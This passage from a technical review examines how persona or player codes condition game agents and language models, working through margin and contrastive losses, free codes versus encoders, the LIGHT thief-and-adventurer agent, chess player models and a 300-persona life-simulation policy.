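$$L_{\text{margin}} = \bigl[\,m - \text{NLL}(x \mid z_{\text{other}}) + \text{NLL}(x \mid z_{\text{own}})\,\bigr]_+$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is higher when the model assigns the text $x$ a lower probability under a given code, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The other code comes from a different person in the same training batch. *Personality Latents* sets $m$ to 0.15. If the NLL is 2.10 under the person's own code and 2.15 under the other, the loss is 0.15 − 2.15 + 2.10 = 0.10. The loss is zero when the NLL under the other code is at least 0.15 higher. A collapsed model gives the same NLL under both codes, so its loss stays at 0.15 on every text.

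A margin of 0.15 becomes a large difference over a whole text. If the NLL is averaged over tokens, as is usual, the person's own code has to make each token about 16% more probable, on average, than the other code does. For a text of 160 tokens, the longest used in this training, that makes the whole text $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, times more probable.

The model can also satisfy the margin without getting better at imitating the person. Raising the other code's NLL from 2.15 to 2.25 removes the loss just as well as lowering that of the person's own code. The main loss limits this, because the other code still has to fit its owner's writing, but it needn't fit texts on subjects its owner never writes about. The formula also has no term for personality, so a code that records only that someone writes about horses could satisfy the margin against most other people's codes.

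### The contrastive loss

The margin loss compares two codes at a time. A contrastive loss compares one record of behaviour with a whole batch of codes, and asks for the right one to stand out. Hong uses a common version called InfoNCE. A small network reads the record of an entire game and summarises it in 64 numbers, the same length as a character code. If $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the summary and code $i$, and code 1 is the one that the agent actually received, the loss is

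$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_1/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i/T}}$$

This is the softmax again, applied to codes instead of actions. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for the right code and 0.6 for each of nine others. At Hong's temperature, $T = 0.07$, the right code gets a probability of 0.66 and the loss is 0.42. At a temperature of 1, it would get 0.12, barely above the 0.1 expected by chance. A low temperature turns modest differences in similarity into large differences in probability, which matters because cosines can't exceed 1.

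If the agent has collapsed, the records contain no trace of the code, and with ten codes the average loss can't fall below $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) shows that the mutual information, which measures how much a record reveals about the code behind it, is at least $\log N$ minus the average loss. An average loss of 0.42 with ten codes would therefore guarantee at least 1.88 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The guarantee can't exceed $\log N$, which grows with batch size. A batch of ten therefore can't establish that 300 personas are all distinguishable, because that would take $\log 300 \approx 5.70$ nats.

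In a game, the agent samples its actions at random, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through a random draw. A contrastive loss on finished records can still adjust the code and the summarising network. To make the policy act more recognisably, a developer can reward it for behaviour that makes the code easier to identify, as Eysenbach and colleagues do in DIAYN. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) describes this setup as a cooperative communication game in which the record is the message and the discriminator decodes it.

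Training with such a reward can start slowly. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a circular dependency in which the policy relies on the discriminator's output to become diverse, but the discriminator can't learn to separate behaviours until they are diverse. Giving each persona its own reward function helps, because the thief and the adventurer then begin to diverge without the discriminator's help, which gives it a difference to detect.

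A contrastive loss has the same loophole as DIAYN's reward, in that a trivial difference can identify a code. An example in *CIC* (2022) places an agent with four codes on a grid of 100 squares. If each code sends the agent to a different neighbouring square, an observer can identify the code every time, so mutual information is at its maximum even though the agent has visited only four squares. Similarly, a thief who always turns left and an adventurer who always turns right would satisfy a contrastive loss even if the thief never stole and the adventurer never fought.

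### Why diversity is not enough

A diversity term rewards differences in behaviour directly. Hong's version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two codes give to each action in the same situation:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) = \sum_a \pi_1(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities match. After the single training step in the constructed example, the thief steals with probability 0.48 and the adventurer with 0.43, a divergence of 0.005. For a convincing thief and adventurer, who steal with probabilities 0.86 and 0.15, it is about 1.2. Hong averages the divergence over pairs drawn from eight sampled personas at 32 game states and subtracts it from the loss with a weight of 0.1. The contrastive loss has a weight of 0.5.

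An average over pairs can be high even when most personas are identical. Suppose seven of eight personas behave in exactly the same way, and the eighth's divergence from each of them is 10 in both directions. Of the 56 ordered pairs, 14 include the eighth persona, so the average is 2.5, twice the figure for the convincing thief and adventurer. The contrastive loss reflects the overlap among the seven. Its average over their records can't be less than $\log 7 \approx 1.95$, because no observer can do better than guess which of them produced a record.

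The divergence also does not depend on which persona shows which behaviour. If the thief and the adventurer swapped behaviour completely, its average over both directions would be unchanged. An observer with exact copies of both policies could still tell which one produced a long record, but a player or a classifier has no such copies and needs the behaviour to relate to the persona in some regular way, especially if the persona is new. The contrastive loss encourages this by requiring the record's summary to resemble the code, which in Hong's agent comes from a written description. When Hong removed that loss, actions often diverged more while identification fell to chance, though the same loss also trains the network that matches records to codes.

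Eysenbach and colleagues disagree more fundamentally with the diversity term. Their objective discourages codes from affecting the choice of action in a given state, so an observer has to recognise a skill by the states it leads to. This makes sense for a robot, because two different joint movements may leave the world unchanged, but it suits personas less well. A polite shopkeeper and a rude one may complete the same sale but differ in how they act along the way.

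### What an encoder restricts

When an encoder produces the codes, the gradient passes through each code to the encoder's weights. All personas share these weights, so an update for one persona also changes the codes of all the others.

Suppose an encoder multiplies a persona's greed score by a single weight to get a one-number code. The thief scores 0.9 and the adventurer 0.8. With a step size of 1, the training gradient would raise the thief's code by 1 and lower the adventurer's by 1 if the codes were free. The encoder's weight instead changes by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which raises the thief's code by 0.09 and also raises the adventurer's, by 0.08. A larger encoder could learn to treat 0.8 and 0.9 very differently, but it would still be limited by what its input contains.

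Bojanowski and colleagues note that free vectors can reach every solution available to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with an encoder and then reconstructs it, as well as some solutions that an autoencoder can't reach. In their experiments, free vectors reproduced images more accurately than a comparable autoencoder on all five datasets. On photographs of celebrities, for example, the mean squared error was 0.010 for free vectors and 0.015 for the autoencoder. The vectors had been fitted to the images they reproduced, so these results show that free vectors store more detail, but they don't show that free vectors generalise better.

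*Personality Latents* adopted free codes partly to find the cause of poor imitation. If a model with an encoder imitates people badly, either the code can't represent a person or the encoder fails to find the right code, and the results don't show which. In preliminary tests, a trained encoder did no better than principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data that ignores the task, and changing the encoder's architecture didn't help. Fitting the codes directly rules out the encoder as a cause of failure, at least for people in the training data.

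But the shared weights also let an encoder produce codes for newcomers. In the greed example, what the encoder learns from the thief applies immediately to a newcomer with a score of 0.85.

### Predicting and refining a newcomer's code

*Personality Latents* therefore trains an encoder alongside the free codes. The encoder reads up to 32 of a person's posts and tries to predict their code, with a loss of

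$$\bigl\| f_\phi(X) - \text{sg}[z] \bigr\|^2$$

where $f_\phi(X)$ is the prediction from posts $X$. The operation sg, for "stop-gradient", treats $z$ as a constant. Without it, gradient descent could lower this loss by moving the codes towards whatever the encoder finds easy to predict, which would bring back the restriction that free codes are meant to avoid.

The encoder gives a newcomer a code in one pass, and gradient descent can then improve it. The language model and the adapter stay frozen, and only the 128 numbers of the code change:

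$$z^\star = \arg\min_z \Bigl( \text{average NLL of the person's posts under } z \;+\; \lambda \|z\|^2 \Bigr)$$

Refinement runs for 60 steps, each using four of the person's posts, and takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. It happens once per person, and the software stores the result. In the tests on personality types, refinement accounted for most of the method's advantage over its rivals.

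The last term penalises the square of the code's length (its norm). In the constructed thief example, every rewarded theft pushes the code further in the same direction. The pushes shrink but never reach zero, so without restraint the code would grow indefinitely. *Personality Latents* reports that unrestrained codes drift out of the region the adapter was trained on, and that the generated text gets worse. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a code of 128 ones incurs a penalty of 1.28, and doubling every number in the code quadruples the penalty. Bojanowski and colleagues use a hard limit instead. After each update, they divide any vector longer than 1 by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8).

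*DeepSDF* (2019), which fits a code to each of many three-dimensional shapes, derives the penalty from probability. It starts by assuming that the codes follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the most probable code given the data minimises the total loss plus a multiple of $\|z\|^2/\sigma^2$. The total loss grows with every observation while the penalty for a given code stays the same, so with enough data the most probable code can be far from zero. *Personality Latents* averages the loss over posts instead, so the penalty pulls a prolific writer's code towards zero as strongly as anyone else's.

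*DeepSDF* finds the code of a new shape in the same way, by optimising it with the network fixed, and can use any number of observed points, even if they cover only one side of the object. Refinement on a handful of posts is equally flexible. Optimisation is slower, however: *DeepSDF* took 9.72 seconds per shape, while the encoder-based methods it was compared with took between 0.01 and 0.32 seconds.

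Xu and colleagues also refine the encoder's estimate, for 100 steps, but they penalise distance from that estimate $\mu_0$ rather than from zero:

$$\mu^\star = \arg\min_\mu \Bigl( L_{\text{choice}}(\mu) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\mu - \mu_0\|^2 \Bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{choice}}$ measures how badly the code predicts the person's own survey answers. Suppose a person's few answers alone are best fitted by setting one number in the code to 3, while the encoder, drawing on thousands of other respondents, estimates 1. If the two terms are equally strong, the refined value is 2. A penalty of the same strength centred on zero would give 1.5 regardless of the encoder's estimate, if the optimisation converged. Xu and colleagues' version therefore seems safer for people who answered only a few questions, as long as the encoder is reasonably good.

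Their refinement also takes less compute, because the gradient passes only through a small decoder that predicts survey answers and never through the language model. The refined code is therefore the one that best predicts answers, which may not be the one that makes the language model sound most like the person. In *Personality Latents*, the gradient comes from the language model's predictions of the person's writing.

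Refined codes can differ from anything the encoder produces, so a decoder trained only on the encoder's output may handle them badly. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps during training, refining every user's code with the decoder fixed and then updating the decoder with the refined codes as input.

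## Game agents trained with one code per character

Cui and colleagues' thief-and-adventurer agent, built in 2023, was an early, small experiment with two characters on a single map. Later researchers using free codes have mostly modelled real players of existing games such as chess.

### The thief and the adventurer

The game runs in LIGHT, a text world with written descriptions of 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,775 computer-controlled characters. Cui and colleagues built a small map in it. Near the starting room, both the thief and the adventurer have things to do, such as finding a hidden dagger in the tavern or taking armour from the armoury. The map then splits into one branch with rewards only for thieves and another with rewards only for adventurers. The game ends when the agent reaches a particular clearing.

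The researchers wrote the rewards by hand. The thief earns points for taking the dagger and for stealing, while the adventurer earns points for collecting a sword and armour and for killing monsters. The agent can do these things in any order or skip them. Any character who reaches the clearing gets a smaller final reward.

At each step, the base agent, KG-A2C, reads the room description, its inventory, its last command and the game's response. It also keeps a knowledge graph, a record of facts such as which objects are in which rooms. It uses the text and the graph to score the possible actions and predict future reward. It builds each command from a verb template and an object, such as "take" and "dagger".

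Cui and colleagues gave each character a freely trained code, which they joined to the observation before a linear layer. They also gave each character its own action scores and reward prediction. In a game played as the thief, the program samples actions from the thief's scores, and the gradient passes back only through the thief's outputs.

Training lasted 10,000 games, with the character changing every two games. The researchers kept the version of the agent that did best in 20 test games, then ran it for 100 games with each code. They measured the percentage of each character's opportunities that the agent took (standard deviations in brackets):

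| Agent | Thief score | Adventurer score | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent, thief rewards only | 93.2% (9.3) | 3.8% (0) | 24.7 |
| Base agent, adventurer rewards only | 3.8% (0) | 99.3% (4.8) | 33.4 |
| Base agent, both rewards, no code | 88.2% (10.3) | 68.6% (7.8) | 33.1 |
| Thief code | 92.9% (17.4) | 3.8% (0) | 22.1 |
| Adventurer code | 4.3% (0) | 99.1% (11.1) | 32.2 |
| Random code | 10.7% (12.8) | 72.7% (37.5) | 26.5 |

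With the right code, the single agent did about as well as two agents trained separately and kept almost entirely to the character it was playing. The 3.8% and 4.3% have standard deviations of zero, so the agent scored the same amount in every game, probably just the final reward for reaching the clearing.

The base agent trained on both characters had no signal indicating which character's game it was in, and it pursued both kinds of reward. So an agent needs some signal to keep the characters apart. But this base agent lacked both the codes and the separate outputs, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the difference in behaviour.

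### How much of the work the code does

The program specifies the character twice, once by feeding in the code and again by choosing which character's action scores to use. Choosing the scores could be enough on its own. Only thief games train the thief's scores, so those scores would come to favour stealing even without the code.

Under some conditions the code is completely redundant. It adds a constant $W_z z_i$ to the output of the linear layer, as any code joined to the input does. Suppose that character $i$'s action scores come from that output through one more linear step, with weights $U_i$ and bias $b_i$:

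$$U_i\,(W_o\,o + W_z\,z_i) + b_i = U_i W_o\,o + (U_i W_z\,z_i + b_i)$$

The term in brackets is constant for each character, so training could produce the same constant by adjusting $b_i$ alone. The code can't add anything beyond $b_i$ unless there is a nonlinear step in between. Cui and colleagues' equation also gives the linear layer's weights a subscript for the character. If this means that each character has its own matrix, the thief and the adventurer already process the room differently before the code has any effect.

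The random-code row is the table's only evidence about the code itself. With random numbers in place of a character's code, the adventurer score was 72.7%. Cui and colleagues do not specify whether the program used the adventurer's action scores or the thief's. If it used the adventurer's, the adventurer score fell from 99.1%, and those action scores were enough to get most of the adventurer's rewards without the right code. If it used the thief's, the adventurer score rose from 3.8%, which would mean a meaningless code turned a thief into something like an adventurer. That seems unlikely, because only thief games had trained those action scores.

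The scores also varied widely between games. Their standard deviation was 37.5, and the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 100% that average 72.7% is 44.6. The agent must therefore have taken nearly all the adventurer's opportunities in many games and very few in others. It wasn't playing the thief in those other games, because if it had played one complete character or the other each time, the thief score would have been about 29%, not 10.7%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the map may draw the agent towards the adventurer's branch.

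So the network does respond to its code, but this doesn't show that the code selects the character. Random numbers could simply disrupt the network, because it wasn't trained on them. A better test would combine the thief's code with the adventurer's action scores. Stealing would suggest that the code selects the character, while slaying dragons would suggest that the output scores do. An even better test would retrain the agent with one set of weights and outputs for both characters, so that only the code differs, and compare it with an agent that has separate outputs and no codes.

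Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment to this last one in *HyperMARL*, but with teams of agents instead of characters. In their Specialisation Game, agents earn rewards by choosing different actions from one another. One setup used a single shared network that received the observation and a label for the agent, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In a linear layer, this label selects one column of trainable weights, so it works much like a free code.

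Adding labels to a shared network raised the average reward, but using separate networks raised it much more. With two agents, the average reward was 0.50 for a shared network without labels, 0.64 for a shared network with labels and 0.88 for separate networks. With 16 agents, the averages were 0.06, 0.13 and 0.64, respectively.

A network with labels can represent the solution, so this failure comes from training. If two agents see the same thing but must act differently, their gradients push the shared weights in opposite directions. Tessera and colleagues measured this conflict. When they removed the observation and left only the label, the conflict almost disappeared and the reward rose. Their remedy is a network that generates a full set of weights for each agent, and in one version it does so from a learned embedding. The method matched separate networks in a task where four agents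 need complementary roles.

A thief and an adventurer in the same armoury also need to act differently on the same observation, so codes alone might have worked poorly there too. But the thief's rewards fix its role from the start, which should make training easier than in the Specialisation Game, where the agents have to settle among themselves who does what.

The two characters are also about as easy to tell apart as characters can be. Their rewards don't overlap, and outside the town an observer could identify the character from its route. The scores count only rewarded actions, so they provide little information about how the agent behaves between those actions. A harder test would use a pickpocket and a con artist who want the same purse, or a larger cast, such as the hundreds of personas for which Hong later trained one policy.

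### Building a rogue

Cui and colleagues next tried to teach the trained agent a third character, a rogue who earns points for some of the thief's actions and some of the adventurer's. (Their earlier preprint describes the rogue's rewards as the union of the two sets. But the rogue's maximum score is 47 and the thief's is 52, which fits a subset better.)

They froze the agent and trained a small attention module on top of it, along with a new code and a new set of outputs for the rogue. The module compares the current observation with each character's action scores, gives each character a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose the thief's scores in the armoury are 0 for "take sword" and 2 for "go east", while the adventurer's are 3 for "take sword" and 0 for "go east". With weights of 0.2 for the thief and 0.8 for the adventurer, the combined scores are 2.4 and 0.4, and the agent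 takes the sword with probability 0.88. The weights can change from room to room, so the rogue can steal in one place and fight in another.

Cui and colleagues tested the module on three maps, with a limit of 3,000 steps. When the adventurer's opportunities came first, or the two kinds alternated, the agent's score levelled off by about 1,500 steps. It learned more slowly when the thief's opportunities came first. The researchers attribute this to the original training, which ended on the thief and left the agent slightly biased towards that character. Early thief rewards then made the module rely even more on the thief's scores, so it took longer to find the remaining rewards.

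A comparison agent with unfrozen weights and no attention module reached the same score, but it needed about 15,000 steps and quickly lost the ability to play the thief and the adventurer. Rotating all three characters during training prevented this forgetting but took more than 40,000 steps. The frozen agent's tenfold gain in speed could come from either the freezing or the module, since the two agents differ in both. Its protection against forgetting comes from the freezing, because the old codes still go through exactly the same computation.

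The attention module blends outputs. Cui and colleagues also tried blending the codes themselves, as a designer would want to do to make a rogue from a thief and an adventurer. They tried a weighted average of the codes, and a weighted average of the codes combined with the observation. In both cases the agent chose actions that fitted whichever code had the most weight, and it failed to learn the rogue. They attribute the failure to the attention layer only scaling the inputs.

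One likely reason is that training used only two codes, so nothing shaped the agent's behaviour for the values in between. But this can't be the whole explanation. If the weights had changed from room to room, the agent could have played a decent rogue by switching between the thief's code and the adventurer's. It didn't manage this, which suggests that the attention stayed on one character.

The same researchers later found that attention got stuck on one network even without codes. In *A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer*, Cui, Peng and Riedl (2024) used a separate frozen network for each of four characters (thief, adventurer, hunter and hoarder), plus a fifth, trainable network, and mixed the networks' actions using attention. Whenever one network's action earned a reward, that network got more weight, until the others had no influence. As a result, characters whose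 rewards came late in the game never had a chance to earn them. To prevent this, the researchers had to add random exploration and a penalty for putting too much probability on one action.

So attention may be partly responsible for the failure to blend codes. A simpler test would have been to give the frozen agent the plain average of the two codes and observe its behaviour, but the 2023 paper reports no such test. It also gives no scores for the failed variants.

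A third variant blended action probabilities instead of raw scores, and it learned the rogue less well because the module applies a softmax to the blended values. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if the weights sum to 1, no action can end up more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as another, however strongly every character prefers it.

Some recent game agents avoid the gap between codes by training on a whole range of values. In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025), a program samples a new style vector before each episode. The vector's numbers set the rewards for particular behaviours and are also given to the football-playing policy as input. Intermediate styles therefore fall within the range used in training. *UBCL* (2025) also steers one policy with adjustable behaviour targets, producing continuously varying play styles. *Coachable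 Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) trains agents to follow style requests in two commercial games, *Horizon Forbidden West* and *Gran Turismo*. In these systems a designer decides in advance which styles can be requested, whereas a free code needs no such list but has numbers with no agreed meaning.

### Free codes for chess players and other individuals

A language model can also learn a free code for a named character. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trains one token to replace the long written instructions that make a model answer as a character such as Jack Sparrow. An ordinary soft prompt struggled when limited to a single vector. The paper suggests that such a prompt can learn surface features of its training text but miss subtler rules, such as never revealing that the character is an AI.

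Chess has far more data on individuals because websites store the games of millions of players. Several studies start from Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human will play. It receives the position and one of 11 learned vectors for the player's skill level. Replacing that vector with one fitted to a single player gives a free code in the strict sense, and every player shares the same output scores.

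In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) trained one code for each of 16 chess champions. They froze Maia-2 and trained only the codes, starting each from the vector for the highest skill level. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 45.0% to 45.5%.

Champions don't always play the same move in the same position, so Sogliuzzo and colleagues also compared overall distributions of moves, on a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (no overlap). With a champion's code, the model's average distance from that champion fell from 0.159 to 0.141. Two separate samples of one champion's own games were 0.046 apart on average, so the codes closed about a sixth of the gap to that baseline. The two most similar champions were 0.101 apart. The model always played its most probable move, and this lack of variety may account for some of the remaining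 distance.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the codes did so little because the network had not learned to respond to differences between individuals, as the theory of frozen networks would predict. Tang, Jiao and colleagues too fitted codes for new players on the ordinary frozen Maia-2, and accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.0%, even with about 2,500 games per player. They then trained the whole network together with a separate code for each of many frequent players, froze it, and fitted codes for new players again. This time accuracy reached 53.2% with only 20 games.

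The extra training does not seem to have made the network better at predicting everyone. With only a skill-level vector, the retrained network was right 50.1% of the time, which is worse than before. Fitting a player's own code to 20 games, starting from that vector, raised accuracy to 52.5%. Some of this gain probably came from correcting the old skill-level vectors, which no longer matched the retrained network.

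In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) isolates the effect of each player's code in a chess model. The code has 32 numbers and is trained with the rest of the network frozen. In a tenth of the training examples, a generic code replaces the player's own, so the model can predict the same moves with either code. Over 1.56 million moves by strong players, the personal code lowered the average loss by 0.41% compared with the generic one, but the share of moves predicted correctly stayed at about 62.8%. Predictions improved for 61.5% of players.

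The effect is small, but the model is already given each player's rating, so the code only has to add what distinguishes a player from others of similar strength. The effect was largest, at 1.35%, in the opening, where players have favourite lines. It was slightly negative when players had less than ten seconds on the clock. It was larger for weaker players, rising from 0.28% just below a rating of 2,500 to 1.39% between 1,000 and 1,250. For players outside the training data, a code fitted to ten moves made predictions worse. A code fitted to about 60 moves, or two games, made them neither better nor worse, and the gain reached 0.94% at 500 moves.

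A code can make almost no difference to any single move and still be clearly detectable in a long record. Carlson's personal codes reduced the average loss from 1.070 to 1.066, so each move was on average only about 0.4% more probable under the player's own code. Over 100 games of 40 moves each, this makes the whole record more probable by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about nine million.

In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) learned a style vector for each of 47,864 chess players and 2,000 players of Rocket League, a football game played with cars. To identify who had played a set of 100 games, they fitted a new vector to those games and found the most similar stored vector. The match was correct 94.4% of the time in chess, where a random guess would be right 0.002% of the time, and 86.7% of the time in Rocket League.

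These figures show that the vectors capture something specific to each person. They don't measure separation in an agent's behaviour, because people played the games. The same limit applies to a classifier that Tang and colleagues trained, which picked the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy from about 20 games. Measuring separation would require having the model play under each code and then trying to identify the code from its games.

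Omi and colleagues tested blending by having their chess model play games. They took 100 pairs of players, each with a weak and a strong player, and moved the weak player's vector towards the strong player's in small steps. At each step, the blended player faced the strong one in 1,000 simulated games. Its win rate rose roughly in a straight line, reaching about half when the vectors matched. They also merged two people's games and fitted one vector to the combined set. That vector was close to the average of the two people's own vectors.

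So blended codes can work, even though they failed for the thief and the adventurer. Omi and colleagues trained on hundreds or thousands of players, whose vectors fill in much of the space between any two. Each vector sets the proportions in which the model mixes a shared set of LoRA corrections, rather than being an input to the network, so blending two vectors also blends the corrections, almost by design. Playing strength also varies by degree, whereas a rogue has to know when to steal and when to fight.

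## Game agents with hundreds of personas and one policy

In May 2026, Hong published a much larger experiment than the one with the thief and the adventurer. Hong's method, the Persona-Conditioned Shared Policy, uses one policy to play 300 characters who work, eat, rest and socialise in a small life-simulation game. The characters share all weights, including the output layer's, so the network gives two characters different action scores in the same situation only if their codes differ. These codes are computed from written descriptions, whereas the thief's code was learned without one.

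### From a description to 64 numbers

Hong's encoder is a frozen language model followed by a trained projection that narrows to 16 numbers. It runs only once per character, and after that the policy works from the 64-number code alone. This keeps the agent fast enough for a game, which has 16 to 33 milliseconds to prepare each frame. Hong's policy takes about 2 milliseconds to choose an action, while a language model with 1.7 billion weights took 43.7 milliseconds to do the same.

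The projection also changes which characters count as similar. The language model's raw numbers track occupation more than personality, so a shy chef may be closer to an outgoing chef than to a shy professor. Hong used the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, to measure how well the distance between two codes predicts the difference in behaviour. The correlation was 0.384 for the raw numbers and 0.728 for the projected codes. Some of this improvement is expected, because the projection and the policy train together and adapt to each other.

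The 300 personas combine 15 personality archetypes, built from Big Five scores, with 20 occupations. Hong trained on the 240 personas from 16 of the occupations and tested on the 60 from the other four (HR manager, professor, data scientist and chef), so the test personas combine the same archetypes with new occupations.

In the main version of the game, four agents on a six-by-six grid choose from 20 actions. Four are movements, and the other 16 are activities that differ in fairly small ways, such as eating a quick or a slow meal, or resting alone or with others. Besides the task reward, an agent earns a style bonus at every step. Hong wrote a Big Five profile for each action by hand, and the bonus is 0.3 times the cosine similarity between the action's profile and the persona's. It ranges from 0.3 for a perfect match to -0.3 for an opposite profile.

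### Identification among 60 personas

To measure separation, Hong ran the trained agent with the held-out codes and used a classifier to match each record of play to one of the 60 personas. Guessing would be correct 1.7% of the time.

| Version of the agent | Reward | Identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method (code enters through FiLM) | 104.1 | 17.0% |
| Code joined to the observation instead | 107.0 | 28.3% |
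| FiLM, no diversity term | 122.1 | 16.0% |
| FiLM, no contrastive loss | 118.4 | 1.7% |
| No persona code | 100.3 | – |

The full method did ten times as well as chance, and joining the code to the observation did 17 times as well. These multiples are large partly because chance is so low. Each archetype appears in four held-out jobs, so a classifier that always recognised the personality and guessed the job would score 25%. The full method scored 17%, so the classifier can't have recognised the personality every time. With the joined code, which scored 28.3%, it might have recognised nearly all the personalities and almost none of the jobs, or some of each. An average is also a poor guide to any one character. If the classifier always recognised ten personas and never recognised the other fifty, the score would be 16.7%.

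The figures are easier to judge when converted to accuracy at choosing between two personas. If the classifier gives every candidate a match score with independent, normally distributed noise and picks the highest, 17% among 60 corresponds to about 81% between two, and 28.3% to about 88%. The conversion is rough, because some pairs of personas are much more alike than others. Still, it suggests that these characters are fairly easy to tell apart in pairs and hard to identify among all 60. That may be enough for a game in which a player compares a few neighbours, but it doesn't support a claim that the agent plays 60 distinct people.

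Separation was much weaker in a larger game with 16 agents on a 12-by-12 grid and 500 personas, 100 of them held out. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy was 4.0% with FiLM and 5.8% with the joined code, compared with 1.0% by chance. The same conversion to a choice between two personas gives about 66% and 71%. The longer list of candidates therefore doesn't explain the whole drop, and the personas were probably harder to distinguish.

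### Higher reward without the contrastive loss

Hong's contrastive loss makes the summary of a game record resemble the code behind it. The main finding is that when Hong removed this loss, identification fell from 17.0% to 1.7% while the reward rose from 104.1 to 118.4. In an earlier version with 12 actions, identification fell from 19.3% to 1.7% and the reward hardly changed.

Reward is a poor guide to how well an agent separates its characters, because a single sensible routine can suit most of them. The agent with no persona code still earned 100.3. The contrastive loss may reduce reward because the projection has to produce codes that match the records as well as help earn reward. A developer who compared versions by reward alone would choose one whose characters the classifier can't identify. In the larger game with 12 actions, however, the agent without the loss earned less (50.1 against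 64.2), and the classifier identified none of its characters.

Hong concludes that, without the contrastive loss, the policy falls back on strategies that ignore the persona, but the results don't establish this. The loss also trains the network that summarises the records, and Hong acknowledges that nothing aligns the summaries with the codes without it. If the classifier depends on those summaries, as it appears to, it would score at chance even if every character behaved differently from the others.

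Other measurements suggest that the characters did behave differently. In the small 12-action game, the correlation between code distance and behavioural difference was still 0.638 without the loss. Hong later ran both 20-action agents in a game engine, where the agent trained without the loss had slightly more varied characters. Its correlation was 0.569, compared with about 0.25 for the full method. That agent may even have earned some of its extra reward by playing the personas better. If the reported rewards are totals for a 128-step game, the style bonus could contribute up to 38 points, more than the 14-point gap between the two agents.

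In the larger 12-action game, however, the correlation fell from 0.725 to 0.253 without the loss, so the loss probably did affect behaviour there. Training a separate new classifier on each agent's records would show how much of the fall in identification comes from the agent and how much from the classifier used to measure it.

The diversity term had a clearer effect on how much the personas differed than on identification. In the 12-action game, removing it cut the average divergence between personas' action probabilities from 5.87 to 0.39, but identification fell only from 19.3% to 14.7%. In the 20-action game, the change in identification was within the margin of error. A classifier can identify personas from small differences if they recur throughout a record, as in Carlson's chess model.

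### New jobs, new personalities and new concepts

Whether FiLM or joining worked better depended on what was new about the persona. With new occupations, joining scored 28.3% and FiLM scored 17.0%. With new archetypes, FiLM did better, at 20.3%. When both were new, FiLM again scored 20.3%, but its difference from joining was within the margin of error. The margins of error account for the number of test records but not for variation between training runs, so I wouldn't read much into FiLM's lead on new archetypes. Joining's lead on new occupations is more reliable because it reappeared in the three runs of the larger game.

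All these tests recombine familiar kinds of material. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games about social dilemmas, provided a harder test. Hong used three of its games, in which agents share a resource they can exhaust, maintain a public good, or play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents received images instead of lists of numbers, so Hong added an image-processing network in front of the policy. Hong used only 12 personas and trained the policy on ten of them.

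Among the ten training personas, the classifier ranked the right one first for 56%, 69% and 63% of records in the three games, compared with 10% by chance. But it never did so for the two held-out personas, "fast mover" and "spinner", in any of 11 training runs. With these two added as candidates, overall accuracy fell to 29%, 41% and 33%. Missing only the held-out personas would have lowered it by just a sixth, for example from 56% to 47%, so adding them also seems to have made the training personas harder to recognise.

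Hong's explanation is that the language model places the two new descriptions among those of the training personas, and that the projection never learned to separate them. It had only ten training personas to learn from. Two held-out personas are too few to show that new concepts always fail, and training on hundreds of varied descriptions might help. Still, the 60-persona result is evidence that the agent can handle new combinations, not that it can play any character a designer describes.

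Skill at identifying personas from game records transferred only partly between games. Hong applied the projection and summary network trained on the public-good game to records from the shared-resource game, where they ranked the right persona first 17.9% of the time. When trained on the shared-resource game and applied to the public-good game, they did so 6.0% of the time, below the 10% expected by chance.

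Identification also doesn't test whether behaviour fits the description. If a persona described as restless always stood still, the summary network could learn to link standing still with that persona, and the classifier would then identify it correctly every time. In the grid world, the style bonus counters this by rewarding actions that suit the persona. The bonus Hong added to one of the Melting Pot games is based on the team's average reward and is the same for every persona, so it doesn't favour actions that suit a particular one.

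### What readers and designers recognised

To test whether people could recognise the personas, Hong asked 30 participants to read records of play from the 20-action game. Each record was a list of coarse action labels, such as "read", "rest" and "eat", and the participant chose which of two descriptions it came from. They chose correctly in 612 of 900 cases, or 68.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

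Accuracy varied widely between records. For 15 of the 30, at least 80% of the answers were correct. For five others, fewer than 40% were, which means that most readers agreed on the wrong persona. Hong blames the labels, which leave out where a character was, who was nearby and how it did something. That is plausible, since "read" could describe a diligent student or someone avoiding a party. But the agent may instead have played those five personas wrongly, and the test can't distinguish the two explanations. Hong's margin of error, from 64.9% to 71.0%, is also too narrow if it is meant to cover other records, because it treats the 900 answers as independent when they concern only 30 records.

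A second test used 50 descriptions that Hong wrote without using the training templates. Most adapt characters or traits from *The Sims 3*, *Animal Crossing*, *Stardew Valley* and the *Persona* series, and 12 are original, such as a burned-out doctor. For each description, Hong compared a list of preferred actions with the three actions the agent chose most often. At least two actions matched for 22 personas, exactly one for 21, and none for seven.

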